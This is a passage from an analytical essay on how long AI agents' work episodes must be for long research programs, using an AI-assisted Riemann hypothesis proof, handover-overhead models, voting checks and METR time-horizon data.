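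By October 20, he had settled on the kind of sum that the finished proof uses:

`G(X) = Σ Λ(n) · (X/n − 1) − X log X + (1 + γ)X`

The sum runs over the whole numbers n up to X. The weight Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise, while γ is a constant of about 0.577. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis (2026)* describes the rest of the argument. The hard part shows that certain combinations of such sums stay below roughly √X over long stretches. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would push them higher somewhere in those stretches, so no such zero exists. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs around 1/2, so none has a real part below 1/2 either. Only the first step needed the chain of lifts, and the other two use well-understood mathematics.

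### Was Alpöge the continuous thinker?

Alpöge had wanted to work on the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. He expected to take it up decades later and tried to learn every tool he might one day recognize in the problem. This preparation probably helped him see the value of a minor argument on the day OpenAI released it. He also steered the work toward a situation that resembled a simpler problem in which two different ideas could already be combined.

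After that, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof relies heavily on automorphic forms, and he said he had little mastery of the subject at the level needed. He expected to understand the complete argument only later, and warned that he might have made some strange and inefficient choices in it. Claude also reconstructed the timeline in his letter. So although Alpöge was involved from beginning to end, he had not been building up the understanding needed for the final steps.

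No single copy of Claude held the full argument either. Written out in ordinary mathematical prose, it came to more than 250,000 pages. At 500 words a page, that is over 160 million tokens, far more than any context window can hold. The complete proof existed only in files. Somebody did have to keep the plan in mind, but it can be explained in a few paragraphs.

Most of what Alpöge contributed also seems to have come from years of learning number theory, not from years on this particular attempt. A model gets much of that general knowledge from its training. Applying the tag-team test here would mean replacing him on October 20 with another expert in the same area, who would get the transcripts of his conversations with Claude. Nobody tried this, but he had been using the new ideas for only two weeks by then, which suggests a capable successor could have caught up fairly quickly.

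That fall he was also working on another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. He and Tristan Buckmaster announced a new solution to it on the same day he announced the Riemann proof, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Riemann proof may have needed continuity, but it did not require all of one person's attention.

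But Alpöge chose the problem, recognized the argument worth building on and saw which analogy to pursue. If he had died in mid-October, a fresh copy of Claude might not have continued along the same line. He played a role like that of the long-serving researchers who direct agents at AI companies, except that his involved one of the most difficult choices in mathematics.

### Results from a single prompt

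OpenAI's October results needed much less human guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a comparison by Quanta Magazine writer Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with the 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. In those cases, nobody stayed with the problem to suggest a better analogy or remember which ideas had failed, so the model had to do both itself.

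If the quasi-Riemann proof came from a single prompt, it is strong evidence that solving such a problem doesn't require a human to think about it for years. Even if it didn't, several hundred results from single prompts show that a model can often find the steps of a new proof, as well as carry out steps that somebody gives it. The evidence is biased, though, because OpenAI chose the problems and published the successes. We can't tell from 377 successes how many attempts failed, or whether the failures were on problems that needed longer thought.

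Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected a proof of the hypothesis to require new concepts, but the AI's proof combined old ones in a way nobody had noticed. It relied partly on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered, and Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". How hard a problem is for people may therefore be a poor guide to how long an AI has to work on it. A connection between two distant subjects can take decades to find if few people know both, but a model trained on both might find it in one episode.

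Within two weeks of the announcement, Radziwiłł, Dunn and other number theorists had figured out much of how the proof works. They had a head start because the proof used some of their own techniques.

### A correct result that nobody could explain

Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a readable paper. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records a complete check that finished the next day. A computer compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written program checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems and found no errors.

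This handover was very successful by one standard, because Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, did not have to talk to Alpöge or trust him. Anyone who wants to prove something else that depends on the Riemann hypothesis can now use the result as Hora uses a finished unit. Collins's laser builders could not pass on a working laser this way, which is why people needed to visit a laboratory.

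Understanding of the proof did not transfer nearly as well. With help from three AI systems, Rubinstein quickly wrote a guide to the proof, and the guide had reached 265 pages by November 22. It covers only the original zeta function, though Alpöge's proof applies to a larger family of functions. Even for that function, the guide reduces the central inequality to 13 separate assumptions rather than proving it. It takes some of what it needs from the Lean code and lists what remains to be written. According to Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

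This doesn't matter to somebody who needs only the theorem, since they can start immediately. But somebody who wants to extend the method to a new problem has to know why the chain of lifts works, where it might break and which of Alpöge's choices were accidental. Reading all the code to find out isn't realistic, because at ten tokens a line it would fill 170 context windows of a million tokens each. A future copy of Claude could search the files faster than a human newcomer, but it would also have to rediscover the ideas behind them.

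The files may be an early draft. A shorter version of the proof appeared on November 25, five days after the first, and Alpöge expected further simplifications soon. The second version of the Fermat proof was also a seventh as long as the first. If agents can shorten a huge correct proof, they might also supply much of the missing explanation, because they will have to work out which parts matter.

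### Proving a theorem and building a theory

In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because solving them should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two existing areas. The proofs from October and November look mostly like new connections. Alpöge described some of the ideas he started from as new, but the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Kakaes that the argument also used most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

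This supports the view that written records are enough. Claude could use the theory fluently without ever having attended a seminar with the people who developed it. This fits Thurston's view that documents capture more of mathematicians' understanding in algebraic fields, which include much of number theory. Claude may also have learned from lecture notes and online discussions, which contain more informal explanation than published papers.

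But the fast proofs don't show that an AI could have built the theory. A proof has a fixed goal, and a computer can check when the agents have reached it. Building a theory starts with choosing definitions and questions, and it may take years to find out whether they were good. That delay makes it hard to reward a model for choosing well, and hard for the next copy of the model to tell from the record whether its predecessor's choices were good.

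The Fermat agents had a chance to build general theory but mostly did not. They defined modularity in terms of one chosen equation and proved restricted versions of Ribet's and Mazur's theorems, because the final proof needed nothing more. Mathlib is meant to contain each theorem once, in its general form, so that people can use it for unforeseen purposes. Nobody had asked the agents for theorems that general, and they might have produced them with different instructions. But the results would have been harder to check, since Lean can verify a general theorem without showing that it is the right generalization.

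Mazur's theorem shows why the choice of question matters. He published it in 1977, nine years before Frey's paper connected elliptic curves with Fermat's equation. An agent working backward from Fermat's Last Theorem in 1977 would have had no obvious reason to prove Mazur's theorem. Wiles could use it later because Mazur had found the question worth answering for its own sake.

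## How long must a single episode be to be useful?

An episode has to be long enough for a worker to find out where the project stands, add something to it, and leave a record for the next worker. We can use a small model to estimate roughly how long that takes. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured, but they help explain why estimates range from eight hours to a year or more.

Suppose every episode lasts T hours. The worker spends r hours taking in the written state and h hours writing up the results, which leaves T − r − h hours for useful work. Compared with a worker who never has to hand over, the project takes longer by

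`overhead factor = T / (T − r − h)`

METR's contractors needed about 80 minutes more than the maintainers. If a newcomer to a research program also needs 80 minutes to catch up, and then 40 minutes to write notes, an eight-hour episode leaves six hours for research. A program that would take one person 4,000 hours, or about two working years, would then take 667 episodes, or about 5,300 hours, which is a third longer.

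If reading and writing take seven hours, each eight-hour episode adds only one hour of useful work, so the same program needs 4,000 episodes and eight times the labor it would need without that overhead. With 80-hour episodes and the same overhead, it needs about 55 episodes and only 10% more labor than without overhead. Progress stops when reading and writing take up the whole episode (r + h = T), as it did for the players in Ought's relay who spent all ten minutes reading.

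Longer episodes therefore help a great deal only when overhead takes up most of each current episode. Lengthening episodes from 8 hours to 80 cuts total labor by 86% if each episode has seven hours of overhead, but by only 23% if each has two.

### Mistakes at handovers

A successor may also misread the notes and build on a false result for months. Suppose each handover has a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the project. The table counts one handover per episode and shows the chance that the program succeeds, with and without checks that catch 99% of these mistakes in time:

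| Episode length | Reading and writing | Episodes | Overhead factor | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2 hours | 667 | 1.33 | 0.1% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 7 hours | 4,000 | 8 | Practically zero | 67% |
| 40 hours | 7 hours | 122 | 1.21 | 29% | 99% |
| 80 hours | 7 hours | 55 | 1.10 | 58% | 99% |

Good checks matter more here than long episodes. A program with checks and 667 handovers is much safer than one with no checks and only 55 handovers. This fits Greenblatt's experience that agents got furthest on software they could test themselves.

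Where no test exists, several copies of a model can check each other by voting. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, the system kept asking for answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

`pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)`

If each copy is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9) and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, voting picks the right answer 99.9% of the time. But if each copy is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers the chance of a right answer to 23%. Voting helps only when a copy is more likely to give the right answer than any single wrong one. On a question that requires unusual judgment, most copies of a model may make the same mistake. If 5% of the fatal mistakes in the example look fine to every copy, checks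 by other copies catch at most 95% of them, and the program with 667 handovers succeeds 72% of the time instead of 94%.

### How reliable is a single episode?

A mistake can also happen during the work itself. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that an agent that can complete a day's work can't necessarily complete two days' work, because one with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. He proposed that METR's results reflect a constant risk of failure, which would give each agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom.

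A later analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton changed his mind. It used a formula with one extra number, k:

`p(success) = e^(−(λt)ᵏ)`

The risk of failure per hour is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was about 0.6 for the AI models and about 0.37 for people. So if a person and an agent have the same 50% horizon, the person does better on much longer tasks and worse on much shorter ones.

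For an agent with a 50% horizon of one 40-hour work week, roughly what METR reported for GPT-6 Astra, the two versions give very different horizons at high reliability:

| Required chance of success | Horizon with constant risk | Horizon with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

The curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as his. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% are very uncertain. But on any of these curves, such an agent would fail much more than 1% of eight-hour episodes. It can complete a long program only if someone or something notices most of the failures.

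A falling risk could also be a reason not to split a task. If an agent fails less often later in a task because it has come to know the task, each fresh copy starts again where the risk is highest. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing a job in one run, with k = 0.6. If ten copies each do a tenth of the job and each restarts the risk curve, the chance of completing the job falls to 77%. One online essay argues for this reason that a single agent that keeps retrying always does better than several that divide up a long plan.

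But the same curve could appear even if no agent learned anything during a task, because some tasks contain traps and others don't. Ord pointed out in his first essay that a group of people with different abilities would also produce such a curve. METR's data show which tasks an agent completed, but not when it went wrong on the others, so it's hard to tell how much of the curve comes from learning and how much from traps. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks suggest that traps explain at least part of it.

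### Why an agent should sometimes stop early

If somebody finds out at the end of each episode whether it failed, the next worker can throw the failed work away and repeat it. This makes long episodes expensive, because a failure wastes more work. With a constant risk and a 50% horizon of 40 hours, an episode of T hours takes 2^(T/40) attempts on average. Multiplying this by the overhead factor gives the total labor, compared with a worker who never fails or hands over:

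| Episode length | With 2 hours of reading and writing | With 7 hours of reading and writing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| 12 hours | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 24 hours | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 40 hours | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 80 hours | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The most efficient length is about 12 hours in the first case and 24 in the second, both well below the agent's 50% horizon. This is again the choice between Simon's two watchmakers, where r + h corresponds to the time spent joining units and failures correspond to the telephone calls. As the agent becomes more reliable, the best length grows, but more slowly than the horizon. An agent with a horizon of 400 hours and seven hours of overhead should work for about 67 hours at a time.

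So a longer time horizon is useful even to a company that runs its agents in short episodes, because it makes each episode less likely to fail. But the calculation assumes that checking is quick and accurate. If it takes months to find out that an episode went wrong, as it may for a choice of research direction, later workers will already have built on the mistake.

### When there is more and more to read

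So far r has stayed the same throughout the program. In a real project, each worker adds results, failed attempts and reasons for decisions, and later workers may need to know them. Suppose every 100 hours of useful work adds one hour to the next worker's reading, and writing up takes one hour. After w hours of useful work, an episode adds

`T − 1 − w/100`

With eight-hour episodes, progress slows long before it stops at 700 hours of useful work. After about 230 episodes, the program has completed roughly 630 hours of useful work, and the next episode adds only 40 minutes. Hiring more workers in sequence does not help, because each of them has to do the same reading.

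Finishing the 4,000-hour program in 80-hour episodes would take about 71 episodes and 40% more labor than a single continuous worker would need. But 80-hour episodes could not advance a program past 7,900 hours, so an 8,000-hour program would need longer ones. As long as r keeps growing in proportion to the work done, no fixed episode length is enough for every program.

If r grows more slowly, a fixed episode length may be enough for a very long time. Suppose the reading grows by half an hour each time the completed work doubles. A 4,000-hour program is about 12 doublings from its first hour, so the last worker reads for six hours. Eight-hour episodes would get stuck only after about 16,000 hours, or eight working years, and 80-hour episodes would never get stuck in practice. A fixed length is enough for a program of any size only if the amount a worker must know stays below some limit.

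The whole record can keep growing as long as this limit holds. In the first Fermat run, the agents could ignore most of the 13 million lines because Lean had already checked them. Naur's programmers had a harder problem, because a sensible change to one part of a program could depend on the design of the whole.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests keeping notes short by training a model to write and use memories, with a penalty for length, because the memories would otherwise eventually outgrow the context window. Its author had not tried this, and expected some risk that the memories would become dense and hard for people to read. A limit on length also doesn't ensure that the notes contain enough. If an agent writes 1,000 tokens of notes for each hour of work, the notes from 4,000 hours would fill four windows of a million tokens. Someone would then have to leave out three quarters of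 them or divide them by subject, perhaps before knowing which will matter.

### Reading is fast, but rebuilding may not be

A model can read a million tokens far faster than a person, who would need about 50 hours at 250 words a minute. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as able to "instantly grasp large bodies of information". If r consisted only of reading, a model could take over almost any project whose important facts fit in its context window.

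Some of the context a newcomer needs was never written down. Epoch AI gives the example of an email that follows up on an earlier conversation. Writing it takes a person much less than an hour, but a model can't do it well without knowing what was said. Recording the conversation would solve this, with some loss of privacy. Much of the context missing from a research project's records may also come from ordinary conversations like this.

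The rest of r goes to understanding that a worker can gain only by working on the problem. Byrnes took a month or two to develop his concepts for the unusual lidar. If every successor had to spend 250 hours rebuilding them, 80-hour episodes would produce nothing, however good the notes were. With 400-hour episodes, the 4,000-hour program would take 2.7 times as much labor as it would without interruption. With 2,000-hour episodes, each about one working year, it would take only 14% more. Whether an AI must be able to work for a year therefore depends largely on the size of this part of r.

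Byrnes thinks a language model with fixed weights never finishes the rebuilding. He distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge, and argues that no system of notes could replace the 20 years that turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old world expert. He also thinks that if a field of science were unlike anything in a model's training data, putting a huge textbook in its context window would not let it understand, criticize and extend that field, because the concepts would not be in its weights.

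*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the same separation between a model's two kinds of memory, but rates the context window more highly. It notes that a 128,000-token window can hold the equivalent of a 300-page book, and that a model can learn a new notation or abstract pattern from a handful of examples there. The model loses what it learned this way when the text is gone. That is a problem if it has to develop a skill over many windows, but not if each new copy can relearn the skill in minutes from the same examples.

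In an online discussion, a reader pointed Byrnes to a 2026 method in which one network turns a document into small changes to another network's weights almost instantly. Byrnes replied that this was still not the kind of learning he meant, in which a system keeps building new concepts on earlier ones for as long as it runs, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. A four-year research program may need much less than that, because it usually adds a limited number of new ideas to a field the model already knows from training.

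### The proposed lengths compared

Few of the people who have suggested a sufficient length say what they assume about r or about mistakes. The table shows what would have to be true for each of them to be right:

| Who | Episode length | Taking in the project | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader of Greenblatt's | 8 hours | Takes a few hours at most, because a coordinator hands out self-contained pieces | A clear goal makes them easy to find, and repeating the work is cheap |
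| Cotra, with doubts | About 80 hours | Fits in part of two work weeks, because good records replace a view of the whole | Agents complete their pieces consistently |
| Greenblatt | A decomposed horizon of one week | Can take most of the week, because labor is plentiful | Extra labor can find and repair many of them |
| Ngo | One year | Can take months, because a year leaves room for it | Agents stay coherent for as long as an expert would |
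| Byrnes | No length, without real accumulated learning | New concepts have to enter the weights | The model fails even if it makes no slips |

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog could not picture an AI that handles eight-hour tasks but nothing longer. The commenter argued that once AIs can handle tasks of a certain length, a coordinating program should be able to split any project into pieces of that length, and the time horizon on well-specified tasks would then "just go vertical". The commenter weakly guessed that eight-hour pieces would be enough for most tasks, except those that need a lot of computing, where a failed attempt is expensive. Current agents already have a 50% time horizon well above eight hours on METR's tasks, but they still don't complete projects of every length, so either eight hours is too short or a 50% chance of success is too low.

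Cotra's condition in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* is that agents can "consistently" do 80-hour tasks, which rules out an agent that fails half of them. If we take consistent to mean 90%, an agent with a constant risk of failure would need a 50% horizon of more than 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. With k = 0.6, it would need about 1,850 hours, which is nearly a year. So her 80 hours may be closer to Ngo's one year than it seems, if Ngo's year only requires the AI to beat most experts on most tasks of that length.

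Greenblatt used a week as an example of a decomposed horizon that could matter a great deal; he didn't say it was the minimum. His definition allows about 100 times the normal labor, so a team with 40-hour episodes could spend 39.6 hours of each one on reading and writing, leaving 24 minutes for the work, and still stay within the limit. An AI that matches such a team hasn't necessarily shown that it can learn a project quickly.

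Ngo's reasons for using length as a measure have more to do with training than with handovers. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he wrote that longer episodes take a model further from anything it saw in training, and that training on long tasks needs more computing and calendar time, so there is less data. If he is right, a company may find it cheaper to improve handovers than to train a model that can work alone for a year. A commenter on the same page instead expected that once models had become really good at tasks of 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour, they would need only a bit more training to manage much longer ones.

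### Many copies or a few long-running ones?

If r is small and stays small, an operator can replace one long-running agent with hundreds of short-lived copies. Even if the copies have to work one after another, their speed makes up for a lot of overhead. If agents work five times as fast as people and never stop, they would finish the program of 667 eight-hour episodes in about 44 days. With seven hours of overhead per episode, the program would need 4,000 episodes and take about nine months, which is still less than the two years a person would need. Experiments that take a fixed time would slow both down.

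Anthropic found that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived equals, with their own goals and nobody in charge. That favors the arrangement in the second Fermat run, which had one agent in charge. Even that run needed a little outside help. Martin describes a program that sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to keep going.

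A lead agent may need to know far more about the project than its helpers do. If so, r can be large for the lead and small for all the other copies. An operator could then use short-lived helpers and concentrate on giving the lead a long memory or very good notes. This would be cheaper than giving every agent a long memory, but the project would still depend on one agent that is hard to replace.

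Epoch AI raised a different objection to very short episodes. If splitting always worked, an AI that could do every one-second task could do everything in the economy, which seems absurd. It said splitting can fail partly because small pieces depend on context from other pieces, and partly because it is hard to tell which piece caused a success or a failure. The second problem could be serious after 667 episodes. A disappointing result might come from a choice in episode 12, and a team that can't find that choice won't know what to change in its next program.

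AI companies' hiring may be evidence that some research can't be split among many workers with little context. One commenter on Greenblatt's post noted that the companies pay extremely high salaries for people with good research taste instead of hiring far more people. But companies may also avoid hiring more people because new employees need managers and months of onboarding, and compete with existing staff for computing. Copies of a model need little onboarding if r is small, so of these problems, only the competition for computing clearly applies to them.

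### How soon could AI research speed up?

If short episodes are enough, AI research can speed up before any model can work alone for a year. The commenter who suggested the idea of a decomposed horizon agreed with Greenblatt that a short one could have a large impact. The commenter thought that even the horizons of early 2026 might be enough, given broader training and a lot of tedious engineering.

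Forecast timelines shortened during 2026. In the spring, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that fully automated AI research had a bit below a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, about twice his earlier estimate. Cotra had given a 10% chance of this happening by the end of 2026. In November, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world.

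These dates depend on agents continuing to improve at real research work, not on a model that can accumulate understanding for years. However, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted.

The speedup could also be very uneven. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post expected AI to bring forward results that people could have reached in two years with existing computing, but to have hardly any effect on results that would have taken 15 years. An advance due in 2029 might arrive in 2028, while one due in 2035 might arrive only slightly early. In the calculation above, r would stay small for the first kind of project and keep growing for the second. The commenter also thought that AI agents would speed up progress more by earning money to pay for more computing than by doing research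 themselves.

### How much would people still do?

Greenblatt expected people to keep supplying the ideas and some of the judgment for a while, as agents ran large parts of a project, doing work that would take humans months. He also thought that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast agents with mediocre judgment could still help a lot. The commenter who had proposed measuring work by short stays expected close human involvement to last longer if agents succeed mainly by dividing up tasks. On that view, misaligned AI would probably also be less of a worry in the early stages.

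A person who stays with a project can keep r small by telling each new agent what it needs to know. If this took 15 minutes per episode, the person would spend about 167 hours on the 667 episodes, or 4% of the original 4,000 hours. But agents working day and night at five times human speed would finish 15 episodes a day, and advising them all would take nearly four hours each day. If the person spent only the 15 minutes a day that Greenblatt suggests, one agent in 15 would get advice and the others would have to rely on the notes.
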